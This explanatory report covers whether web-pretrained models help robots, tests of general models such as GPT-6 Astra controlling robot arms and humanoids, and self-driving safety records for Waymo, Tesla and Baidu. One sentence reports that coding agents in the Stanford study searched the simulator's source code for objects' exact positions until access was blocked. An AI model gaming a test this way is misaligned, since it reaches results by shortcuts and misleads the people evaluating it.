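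The group then repeated the experiment with starting models pretrained on different shares of the company's varied robot data. The human videos did not help a VLM trained only on web data, or a model pretrained on a quarter of the company's combinations of scenes and tasks. Clear gains appeared at 75% and above, and they were larger when the model had also trained on other types of robot. For the dresser, the videos gave no benefit up to the 50% level and may have done some harm.

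The researchers think that varied robot training leads a model to represent an action the same way whichever body performs it. They plotted each model's internal representations of human and robot recordings. The two formed separate groups in models with little pretraining and overlapped more as pretraining increased. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the overlap could be a side effect of whatever made the models better. Models trained on more varied data had probably also seen more data, so the amount may account for part of the result.

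Web pretraining alone was therefore not enough to let a robot learn from watching people. Nobody ran the experiment without a VLM, so it is unclear whether the web-trained weights were necessary. The tests were also narrower than "learning from human video" might suggest, because the videos showed the same home, objects or rule used in the test and mostly taught the robot where things go. Still, clearing the table and sorting eggs involved no separate step in which the model chose subtasks, so the gain there must have come through its prediction of movements.

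Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*, tried to teach a robot skills that were absent from its training data. Their model, HOST, takes one video of a person as input and needs no change to its weights. It estimates how far the robot has got in the demonstrated task, predicts what the robot's cameras should see next, and computes the movements needed to produce that view. A new skill takes 29 seconds on average, and the average success rate was 62%. The strongest models that received only a written instruction, including π0.5, scored about 17%, which is 45 points lower.

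That comparison is useful for measuring how well a robot can do with words and prior knowledge when the required skill is new. It is unfair as a comparison of models, because a video contains much more information about a movement than a sentence does. A better comparison is with earlier methods that received the same video, and the best of those scored 43 points lower than HOST. The strongest conventional model needed 50 robot demonstrations per task to reach 56% success, and its success on tasks it had previously mastered fell to 43%.

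Before HOST learned skills from a single video, it had trained on 193,462 robot recordings from 229 tasks and on 5,847 human videos paired with robot recordings. Several of the researchers worked at the robot company X Square Robot, and the researchers ran the competing methods themselves. Still, HOST and the Physical Intelligence experiment both suggest that a model needs broad experience of robot movement before a little human video can teach it something new.

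### Web data or physical data?

The robotics company Generalist offers a competing explanation for recent progress, claiming in connection with its GEN-1.5 model of August 2026 that generalisation now comes from physical data and not from what a model learned on the web. This is the company's account of its own product. A matched ablation on objects and instructions absent from the physical data would test it.

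The experiments with human video partly support Generalist's explanation, because whether the videos helped at all depended on the variety of the robot data. The small effect of removing web data from π0.5's training mix is also consistent with it. But physical data can't easily explain how RT-2 recognized Taylor Swift. A company could record robots for years without covering every brand, face, symbol and language that its customers might mention, and a VLM's pretraining already covers many of them.

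Both explanations may be right about different parts of the job. If physical data grows quickly, web training could account for less of a robot's skill at handling objects, even if web data remains the cheapest way to teach it what things are called. That would weaken the case for weight transfer but add little support for the narrow view, because training a transformer on physical data would still be method transfer.

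### Paid work

None of the tests above was paid work, and their success rates help explain why such models are hard to sell. Guo and colleagues' model succeeded 81% of the time in familiar conditions, so it failed about one time in five. If failures did no damage and were independent, the chance of success within three attempts would be 99%. In changed conditions, where the model succeeded 57% of the time, that chance would be only 92%, and in practice a robot that fails because of bad lighting will probably fail again for the same reason. Such models are therefore better suited to jobs in which the customer can keep the lights, cameras and tables the same, dropping an object does little damage, and a person is nearby.

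Parcel sorting has all of these features, but Ambi's method grew out of Dex-Net, so its commercial success is not evidence that web pretraining is worthwhile. Physical Intelligence chose to put research ahead of sales. Hausman told Understanding AI that the founders looked for investors who would accept a research company not "oriented around short-term revenue".

Web pretraining offers relatively little to a customer who needs one task done in one place, since RT-2 was no better than RT-1 at familiar tasks. It becomes valuable when the objects, rooms and requests keep changing, as they do in homes. Measured success rates are also lowest in those settings.

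## Can a general-purpose model control a robot directly?

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are small compared with today's language models. The newsletter Understanding Robots puts the largest VLAs in wide use at about 15 billion weights, and cites estimates in the trillions for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Direct control means using the larger model to operate a robot without retraining it. Published success rates range from 0 to 100%, depending on the model, the task and how much of the work the control interface handles.

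### Anthropic's tests

Berman and colleagues published their tests of twelve models in July 2026. To control a legged robot directly, a model had to set the force of every motor on either a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints or a humanoid G1 with 29. Keeping such a robot upright takes about 83 commands a second. The models managed 0.2 to 0.4, even without extended reasoning, so the researchers paused the simulator while each model computed its next command. Even with these pauses, Claude Opus 4.6 could balance the Go2 but could not get it to stand up, and no model ever got the humanoid up from the floor, so speed was not the only obstacle.

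The simulator kept running during the arm tests because a robot arm fixed to a table can't fall over. The tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark of kitchen jobs such as putting a plate on a stove. At each turn the model gave seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position and angle and whether it should open or close, then received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors. Each model attempted each of 40 tasks five times. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of its 200 attempts (5.5%), and many models never succeeded. MolmoAct, a VLA, scored 86% on LIBERO, according to Understanding Robots.

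Scores did improve across model generations. On an average covering most of the robots and tasks, Claude Opus 4 got 0.115 and Mythos Preview 0.389. Newer models reached, touched and grasped the right object more often, even when they then failed to finish the task. Some of this came from better vision. Older Claude models did better with another model's written description of the scene than with the camera images. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the description, so they must have been getting spatial information from the images that the description left out. This is some evidence that the spatial weakness Fei-Fei Li described in 2025 was shrinking.

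Walking to a target was easier when a ready-made controller moved the legs and the model chose only speed and direction. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on eleven simulated navigation tasks. But on a real Go2 robot, no model completed a loop of the office corridors. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot toward its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

### A different interface

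Four days after Anthropic's report, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) at Stanford published nearly the opposite result for a similar arm. In *VIA*, they let ordinary coding agents operate the robot much as the agents would operate design software. The July version reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 completed three LIBERO tasks 96.7% of the time. The model also arranged seven coloured blocks into a rainbow on every attempt.

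The agent's control loop in simulation works like this:

1. Software builds a three-dimensional picture of the scene from depth cameras. The agent can turn this picture and zoom in.
2. The agent places a virtual gripper in the picture by clicking near an object, then shifts or rotates it.
3. After each adjustment the agent gets a new image, which shows the virtual gripper against the real scene. The real arm has not moved yet.
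4. Once the position looks right, the agent submits it, and a conventional controller moves the real gripper there.
5. The agent looks at the result and plans the next position.

In Anthropic's tests, the model had to convert an image into numbers for a movement, and it could check those numbers only after the arm had moved. The Stanford agent could correct a bad estimate before it did any harm. The simulator also gave it exact depth information.

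The studies therefore differed in interface, model and tasks. Anthropic's own data gives the best estimate of how much an interface can matter. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten LIBERO tasks rose from 6% to 32% when the researchers gave it a cursor that it could move over the gripper's camera image to read the object and distance at that point. Depth maps and object outlines made little difference. Information about a specific point seems to have helped the models more than additional images did.

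The choice of tasks could also explain a lot. The Stanford group used three LIBERO tasks: turning a stove knob, opening a drawer and putting a bowl on a plate. Mythos Preview had five attempts at each of 40 tasks and succeeded 11 times, an average of 5.5%. In the extreme case where all 11 successes came from just three tasks, its success rate on those three would have been 73%.

To measure the effect of the model, Hu and colleagues later ran six models behind the same interface, with ten attempts per task. They added two harder tasks, fitting a square nut onto a peg and balancing two blocks side by side on a third:

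| Model | Three LIBERO tasks | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% |

This is close to the generation test described earlier. As the transfer view predicts, stronger general models controlled the robot better, with no robot training by the researchers. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that a VLM's general ability was a poor guide to how good a VLA it would make. One possible reason is that direct control uses the whole model, including its ability to plan and notice mistakes, while fine-tuning a VLM to imitate operators may use mainly its vision.

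The researchers had to block the agents' access to files and the internet. Otherwise, some agents searched the simulator's source code for the objects' exact positions.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

Results improved with Astra even without a helpful interface. Jay Chooi, co-founder of the independent robot evaluator Robocurve, told Understanding Robots that success at placing a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. Those percentages require at least about 20 attempts per model, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

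Hu and colleagues found a similar change when they removed the virtual gripper and had the models send commands straight to the controller. Earlier models did poorly, but Astra still succeeded 93% of the time. Fable 5 had reached 85% with the virtual gripper, so it could evidently plan most of these tasks. Much of Astra's advantage may come from its ability to convert what it sees into accurate coordinates without help.

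The largest evaluation so far is by Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, who ran Astra through more than 2,000 trials. At each turn the model can request a movement, look back at earlier images, or ask whether the task is complete. A movement request contains a shift Δp, a rotation Δq and a setting for the gripper, and the controller computes the target from the gripper's measured position and orientation:

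p_goal = p_start + Δp

q_goal = Δq ⊗ q_start

Here ⊗ applies the new rotation on top of the current orientation. One request can specify a shift of at most 20 cm and a turn of at most 90 degrees. The controller rejects movements that the joints can't make, but it doesn't check whether the arm will hit something. Astra then receives new images and the remaining position error, and chooses its next action.

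The main results cover 164 simulated tasks from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the robot is | GPT-6 Astra | A trained robot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | One arm, changing cameras, lighting and layouts | 83.5% | 85.5% (starVLA-π, rerun) |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two arms | 76.0% | 66.8% (OpenWAM-α, rerun) |
| UniVTAC | Gripper with touch sensors | 72.5% | 62.9% (FTP-1, reported) |
| RoboDojo | Grippers, 42 varied tasks | 26.9% | 19.3% (DM0.5, reported) |
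| RoboCasa GR1 | Humanoid with dexterous hands | 19.0% | 60.5% (OpenWAM-α, reported) |

Zhou and colleagues describe this performance as zero-shot because nobody changed the model's weights. But in all five runs the prompt contained a demonstration, with video frames, written steps and a recording of the movements. In a separate experiment on five difficult LIBERO-Plus tasks, such demonstrations raised Astra's success rate from 64% to 86%, so the scores in the table would probably have been lower without them. The trained models had also learned from demonstrations, usually far more of them. The table compares two ways of using demonstrations, and Astra's takes much less work to set up for a new task.

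The tests also used fewer trials than the official protocols require, at 10 or 20 per task. On LIBERO-Plus, Astra made 400 attempts, while the full benchmark has 10,030 task variants. An 83.5% success rate over 400 attempts has a standard error of about 2 points, so Astra and starVLA-π are effectively tied. The 9-point lead on RoboTwin is too large to be sampling noise. Some of the competing scores come from the researchers' own reruns, which they say came close to the published figures. Others come from published reports, where the trials and rules may have differed.

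Even with these reservations, general-purpose models went from 5.5% on LIBERO tasks without aids, Anthropic's best result in July, to matching trained VLAs on a harder version of those tasks within about three months.

The result with dexterous hands was much worse, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because each hand has many more joints to coordinate. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gives reason for caution about that explanation. It tested the model on a simulated G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands, on tasks such as bending to pick something up and handing it over. With examples in its prompt, Astra succeeded in 111 of 126 attempts. However, it also had software for calculating joint angles and for writing its own calculations, which may have provided help that it lacked in RoboCasa. The tasks also differed from those in RoboCasa, and the results cover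 only 126 of 180 test episodes.

### Depth and touch

Zhou and colleagues also tested which information Astra could use. On four LIBERO-Plus tasks, it succeeded 47.5% of the time with images alone, 60% when it also had the cameras' positions and lens data, and 67.5% with exact depth maps. Its distance estimates were off by about 2 to 4 cm on average in three examples, which is too inaccurate for grasping a cup in one movement. Astra can still succeed because it looks again after each movement and corrects the error as it gets closer.

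The touch experiment is relevant to Brooks's argument that robots lack the data for dexterity. On five tasks with simulated touch sensors, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone and 16% with touch alone. Adding pictures of the sensor readings to the camera images raised the success rate to 30%, and giving the measured forces as text raised it to 50%. In one case, the forces rose sharply as the model pushed a bottle onto a shelf, and it responded by backing off, correcting the angle and trying again.

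A model that learned mostly from text and images could use touch data given to it as numbers. But it still failed half the time, and three force components per contact are a tiny part of what a human fingertip detects. The experiment shows that touch data can be useful before anyone has collected enough of it to train a model, but not whether such coarse data could ever be enough for lighting a match.

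### Where Astra fails

The researchers sorted the 164 tasks by the abilities they require. Astra succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks that depended on understanding the instruction, but only 36% of those that required precision. The researchers interpret this as a gap between knowing what to do and being able to do it. The pooled figures overstate the precision problem, because nearly half of the precision attempts came from the benchmark with dexterous hands, where Astra did badly at everything. On RoboTwin, Astra did slightly better on precision tasks (77.5%) than on the benchmark as a whole.

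Rotation is a more consistent weakness. Tasks that involved turning, pouring or moving something around a hinge had below-average success on all five benchmarks. To study this, Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-GeoMotion, which has familiar objects and simple instructions but requires awkward movements, such as turning a long bar while guiding it through a narrow opening or standing a book upright in a slot. Without a demonstration, Astra completed 4 of 36 scenes. With a demonstration, it completed half of them, but it never managed to turn a package, put it in a drawer and close the drawer.

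Many failures occurred because a movement that looked sensible by itself made a later one impossible. Astra opened a drawer that then blocked its way to the bowl it was supposed to put inside. It also grasped a block correctly but twisted its wrist so far that it reached a joint limit before it could place the block. Demonstrations help because they show a sequence of movements that is known to work.

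### Real robots

Three groups have tried Astra on physical robots, with quite different results:

| Test | Robot | Extra help | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Stretch 4, one arm on a wheeled base | Virtual gripper | 24 of 25 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Helios, two arms on a wheeled base | None | 10 of 25 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Helios, two arms on a wheeled base | One demonstration | 20 of 25 |
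| Yu and colleagues | Two ARX R5 arms on a table | None | 22 of 48 |

In the Stanford trial, the robot started from random positions in a room. It had to find a lamp and pull its chain, fetch a toy lion from a shelf and put it in a drawer, fold a towel, wipe a mark off a table, and open a basket. Its only failure was grabbing the lamp's stem instead of the chain, which was the same silver colour. The tasks involved soft objects and remembering things that were out of view, but none needed a very tight fit. The depth data was much poorer than in simulation.

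In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Astra put a small block in a bowl five times out of five, but it pushed a block into a closely fitting cup only twice and never grasped a mango that was too long for the gripper and lay next to a peach. It also knocked over a shelf while rearranging it. With one demonstration of a similar task, its successes rose from zero to three out of five at grasping the mango and from two to five at pouring. In one attempt, it poured out two objects at once, which the demonstration had not shown.

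Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Robot-Bench*, independently tested Astra without demonstrations on 16 household tasks, which they built both physically and in simulation and grouped by the kind of contact required. On real robots, Astra succeeded in 80% of attempts when the robot only had to hold an object in the right place and line it up. The rate was 48% when the robot also had to control a force, for example to pull a drawer or lift jelly without damaging it. Astra failed all 12 attempts at tasks that also required the robot to let go and take a new grip partway through, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. Results in simulation were similar, with 42% success overall against 46% on the real robots.

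With only three attempts per task, the individual scores are imprecise. Twelve failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%. The robots also had no touch sensors, so Astra had to judge forces from images. Still, Yu and colleagues used different robots and tasks from Zhou and colleagues, and in both studies Astra, working without help, completed a little under half of its attempts. These results suggest that copycat demonstrations of simple pick-and-place are real but unrepresentative of household work.

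### Speed and cost

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Astra took an average of 7.8 minutes per LIBERO-Plus task, roughly nine times as long as the starVLA models. On RoboDojo it took 28 minutes. Before Astra's release, Robocurve had Claude Opus 5 put a block in a bowl covered with paper. The model inferred that it had to remove the paper, but it took seven minutes to do a job that takes a specialised model about seven seconds.

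At 7.8 minutes per object, a robot would handle fewer than eight objects an hour, while Ambi's parcel machines handle roughly 500. Hu and colleagues put the cost at a few dollars per successful attempt on most tasks. That could be acceptable for a rare and valuable job, such as resetting a laboratory experiment overnight, but hardly for sorting parcels.

Slowness mainly costs money for a stationary arm, but it causes failure for anything that moves while the model is computing. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their system couldn't catch a ball. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second up to 83 would take about eight or nine doublings in speed. Models may get faster, but situations that require a robot to react within milliseconds would be the last to benefit.

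One solution is to let the large model plan while a small, fast one moves the robot. Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, takes 73 milliseconds to compute one second of movement. Berman and colleagues tried this approach with MolmoAct controlling the robot, and every general model they tested made it worse on familiar tasks. Mythos Preview overrode MolmoAct too often, including when MolmoAct was right. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts.

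More recent combinations look better. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared direct control with hybrids, in which Astra reviewed a trained model's proposed movements or gave that model commands. The hybrids scored higher overall in several studies of object handling. In some successful runs, Astra only set up the conditions the trained model needed for its next action. If this division of labour works best, the large model would still contribute, but it would no longer control the robot directly.

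### Robots as tools

Phillip Isola of MIT thinks the most important effect of using general-purpose models may be on how quickly new abilities spread among robots. In *Robot-Use Agents*, he compares such a model to a puppeteer who can pick up any robot, just as today's agents can use a calculator or a web browser. Companies currently adapt a model to each type of robot and run it on board, which takes considerable effort. A model in a data centre would need only access to the robot's sensors and motors. Each new version could then improve every connected robot at once, without any change to the robots' hardware. Isola accepts that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems.

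The Astra tests give his argument some support. Within two months of Astra's release, researchers had used it on at least four kinds of physical or simulated robot without retraining it. A VLA would normally need new data for each body. The poor RoboCasa result shows that some bodies are much harder than others, but researchers could find that out in weeks, whereas a new VLA might have needed months of data collection.

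Sceptics reply that controlling many robots slowly is of limited use. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and will not "just take over everything". It is also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need a smaller onboard model in case the connection failed. Haoxiang You of Yale said that Astra's abilities had shocked people in the field, but that it is "not very useful" for controlling robots at present. But Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks that one large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

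Isola acknowledges the delays and says that reliability matters most where mistakes are dangerous. He expects both problems to be solved, but gives no timetable. He also points out that a device that accepts commands from a remote model could be vulnerable to hackers.

### Could Astra have trained on robots?

The doubt about undisclosed training data applies to Astra too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could describe a model trained with or without robot data. The company employs people who work on robotics, and one of them posted a widely shared video in which Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra's training could plausibly have included some robot recordings or simulated robot tasks.

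Several results are hard to explain by the model having memorised benchmark tasks. The Stanford group invented the rainbow task, and Yu and colleagues built their own objects and scenes. The data sheet for the Stretch 4 dates from May 2026, so there were probably few recordings of that robot when OpenAI trained Astra. But a model could have learned general robot skills from other arms and tasks, as VLAs do, and testing it on new tasks would not reveal this.

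The trend across models is somewhat better evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol belong to the same generation and probably trained on similar data, yet Sol succeeded 73% of the time on the Stanford tasks and Terra 38%. Stronger Claude models also did better than weaker ones. Robot data could explain the whole pattern only if both companies had used it and larger models had learned much more from it. That is possible, but it requires more assumptions than the explanation that better vision and planning also help with robots.

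Astra's spatial skill could also plausibly come from a source other than robot data. OpenAI presented the model as a large advance in using computers, and its examples included three-dimensional models of a house and a car transmission. Learning to place parts accurately in design software could help a model place a gripper, which would be true transfer from digital to physical work.

If OpenAI used a lot of robot data to train Astra, the results would be weaker evidence of what language and images contribute. They would still show that a single general-purpose model can control several kinds of robot without a separate action model, which many roboticists doubted a year earlier. Retraining Astra without any robot recordings could show whether its ability to control robots comes from those recordings or from language and images, but only a few companies could afford to train a model that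 large.

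## Have language models changed self-driving?

Self-driving now works well enough that driverless taxis give hundreds of thousands of rides a week. But Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest service in the United States, opened it to the public two years before ChatGPT came out, so the success of self-driving doesn't by itself show that language models helped. The evidence that self-driving works is much stronger than the evidence that language models made it work.

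### Growth since 2024

Waymo started in 2009 as a project inside Google. It first offered the public driverless rides in October 2020, in Phoenix, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Its paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in ten US cities by March 2026, according to a company post reported in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. At that rate, weekly rides doubled about every 6.6 months. With a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, the March 2026 figure is about 24 rides per car per day.

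Waymo launched in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September 2026, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The total was 15 by some counts from November. The service is still small compared with ordinary ride-hailing. Uber provides more than a million passenger trips an hour, so it takes about half an hour to provide as many trips as Waymo did in a week in March.

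Waymo's filings with the California Public Utilities Commission are more detailed. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. At that rate, rides would double about every 20 months, much more slowly than Waymo's national rides had been growing up to March. Over the full July to September quarter, rides fell 3% from the previous quarter, while miles driven rose 18% to 33.3 million. The cars carried no passenger for 47.9% of those miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new areas, but the filings don't show which explanation is right.

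In the same three months, Waymo's cars stopped for help from remote staff 161,824 times. That is about four stops per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles, and the rate per mile was unchanged from the previous quarter. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and requested help determining whether the bus had active signals, according to preliminary findings by federal investigators summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). An agent in Michigan wrongly answered no, although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past.

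### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crash rates with those of people driving in the same cities:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

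Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that federal regulators require, regardless of fault. The human rates come from police records. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human benchmark and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

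The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about three. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure. The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

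These are Waymo's figures about its own product, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published one in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not really crashes, then kept only crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

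The two studies' results agree less well by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The studies count different kinds of crash, which could explain much of the gap. But Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, is more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix, so its San Francisco result depends heavily on whether the benchmark was adjusted correctly.

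IIHS also criticised the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for the other American companies.

### Why proof takes so many miles

If a type of crash happens at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is below r, this chance has to be 5% or less, which requires

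m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

The table applies this to Waymo's human benchmarks and to the US death rate, which is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed, with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | about 0.012 | 250 million |

These distances assume a perfect record, and an imperfect one requires far more miles. If a driverless car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, the car will average 0.8N deaths over a distance in which human drivers would cause N. Random variation in the human number is about √N, so a statistician has an even chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence once 0.2N equals 1.645√N. N is then about 68, and human drivers would cause that many deaths over 5.6 billion miles, about twenty times as far as Waymo had driven.

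Researchers therefore rely on injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to count. Waymo's record on those is strong evidence, but it does not yet establish a death rate. The calculation also treats r as fixed, but Waymo keeps changing its software and the roads it drives on, so millions of miles on city streets are weak evidence of how a newer version will behave on a freeway.

### Tesla and the Chinese services

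Tesla's robotaxi service is far behind what its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised in 2025, when he said it would reach half the US population by the start of 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) reports that driverless Teslas began serving customers in Texas in 2025, with several glitches. Tesla now runs a limited service in Texas and Florida with modified Model Y cars, some of which carry a human backup driver, according to International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*.

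On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its first Cybercabs into service in Austin. The cars have two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Texas had registered 45 of them. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the car meets safety standards. The audit concerns vehicle rules, so it is little evidence of how well the software drives.

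China's services are closer to Waymo's in scale. Baidu (2026) says its Apollo Go cars have operated in 28 cities worldwide and driven over 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) with nobody at the wheel. They averaged one airbag deployment every 14.4 million kilometres, or about 0.11 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05 for airbags in its own cars and 0.29 for those in any vehicle involved. Baidu doesn't say which of these it counts, and the two companies drive on different roads, so these rates aren't a sound basis for ranking them.

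### What Waymo's cars still get wrong

In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways because its cars had driven into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June to fix the software, and returned to freeways at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* notes that this happened after Waymo had made corrections. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the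 company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. By December 2025 the Austin school district had issued it 20 citations for passing stopped buses. Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but most of the violations now under review happened after the update. NHTSA therefore opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA is also investigating a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car, braking from 17 miles an hour, hit a child who had run out from between stopped vehicles. The child reported minor injuries.

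In June 2026 CNN counted hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or driving into crime scenes. Waymo called these largely isolated, and most rides go smoothly. Calculating a rate from CNN's count would also require the number of miles driven. In Los Angeles, for instance, crashes involving Waymo tripled in a year while the rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

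Such failures may not appear in crash statistics, because many of them end without a collision. General knowledge ought to prevent them. People don't need practice at every roadworks to know that driving through a row of cones can be wrong even when the car fits.

### Before and after the language models

Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released and well before any developer could start from a capable VLM. The service reached San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* described combining its driving models with VLMs in October 2024, and still called the combination its next generation of models. Most of the 50 million miles that IIHS studied therefore probably came from earlier software. Those cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so language-model weights can't have been necessary for a safe driverless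 taxi.

The new models could have made the cars better since then, but the injury figures show no obvious improvement. At the end of 2025, after just over 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Six months and roughly 100 million miles later, the cumulative figure was still 82%. If the injury rate had halved during those extra miles, that figure would have risen to about 85%. This is a rough check, because the benchmark doesn't fully adjust for a harder mix of streets, which could hide an improvement, and Waymo may have introduced the new models gradually.

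The growth in rides is even harder to interpret, because Waymo also expanded to new cities and made better use of each car around the time it began using VLMs.

### Driving as a language

Method transfer to self-driving is easier to document. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a 2025 talk by a senior Waymo engineer, describes a model called MotionLM that Waymo researchers published in 2023. It predicts how vehicles and pedestrians will move, and its architecture resembles a language model's. In place of words it has a vocabulary of small movements, so that a path through an intersection becomes a sentence of motion tokens. In symbols, the model estimates

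p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = ∏ₜ ∏ₙ p(aₜⁿ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

where S is the scene, aₜⁿ is the movement of road user n at time t, and Aₜ collects everyone's movements at that time. Each prediction depends on what all the road users did a moment earlier. If one car slows at an intersection, the model can predict that the other will go first, and Vanhoucke accordingly compares driving to a conversation.

Training for self-driving has also come to resemble training for language models. Imitation alone does not teach a model which mistakes matter most, so Waymo researchers added a second stage in which the model learns from rankings of its own outputs, similar to the stage that makes chatbots more helpful. In Vanhoucke's examples, simulated cars came too close to pedestrians and to the vehicle in front before this extra training. Afterward, they yielded or stopped more as a person would.

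He also reports that these driving models, like language models, improve with more data, more weights, and more computing during use. But motion models of this kind learn from driving records, so a company with enough driving data can keep improving them without knowledge from web text. This supports method transfer and gives some reason to expect less from weight transfer.

Waymo has a lot of such data. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, its 271.3 million miles amount to about 1,550 years of driving, compared with about one year in the largest robot data set that Goldberg knew of. Pretraining seems to help robots most where data is scarce. If the same is true of driving, it should help little with an ordinary left turn, for which Waymo has plenty of data. A VLM would help most with situations where data may still be scarce, such as a burning car, a flooded street or a mattress in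 the road.

### Inside the Waymo Foundation Model

Waymo does use a VLM, and has explained how it fits in. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a system with three main parts:

1. A *sensor fusion encoder* combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It identifies objects and supplies the information for quick reactions.
2. A *driving VLM* interprets camera images more slowly. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, and fine-tuned it on driving data.
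3. A *world decoder* takes in the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map, and generates trajectories, the paths that the car could follow.

*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the vision-language model passing two kinds of output to the decoder. One is embeddings, the lists of numbers inside the network, and the other includes text and reasons for a decision.

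Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes beside it may be empty, so the encoder detects room to drive through. But the vision-language model can recognise the fire as a danger and prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

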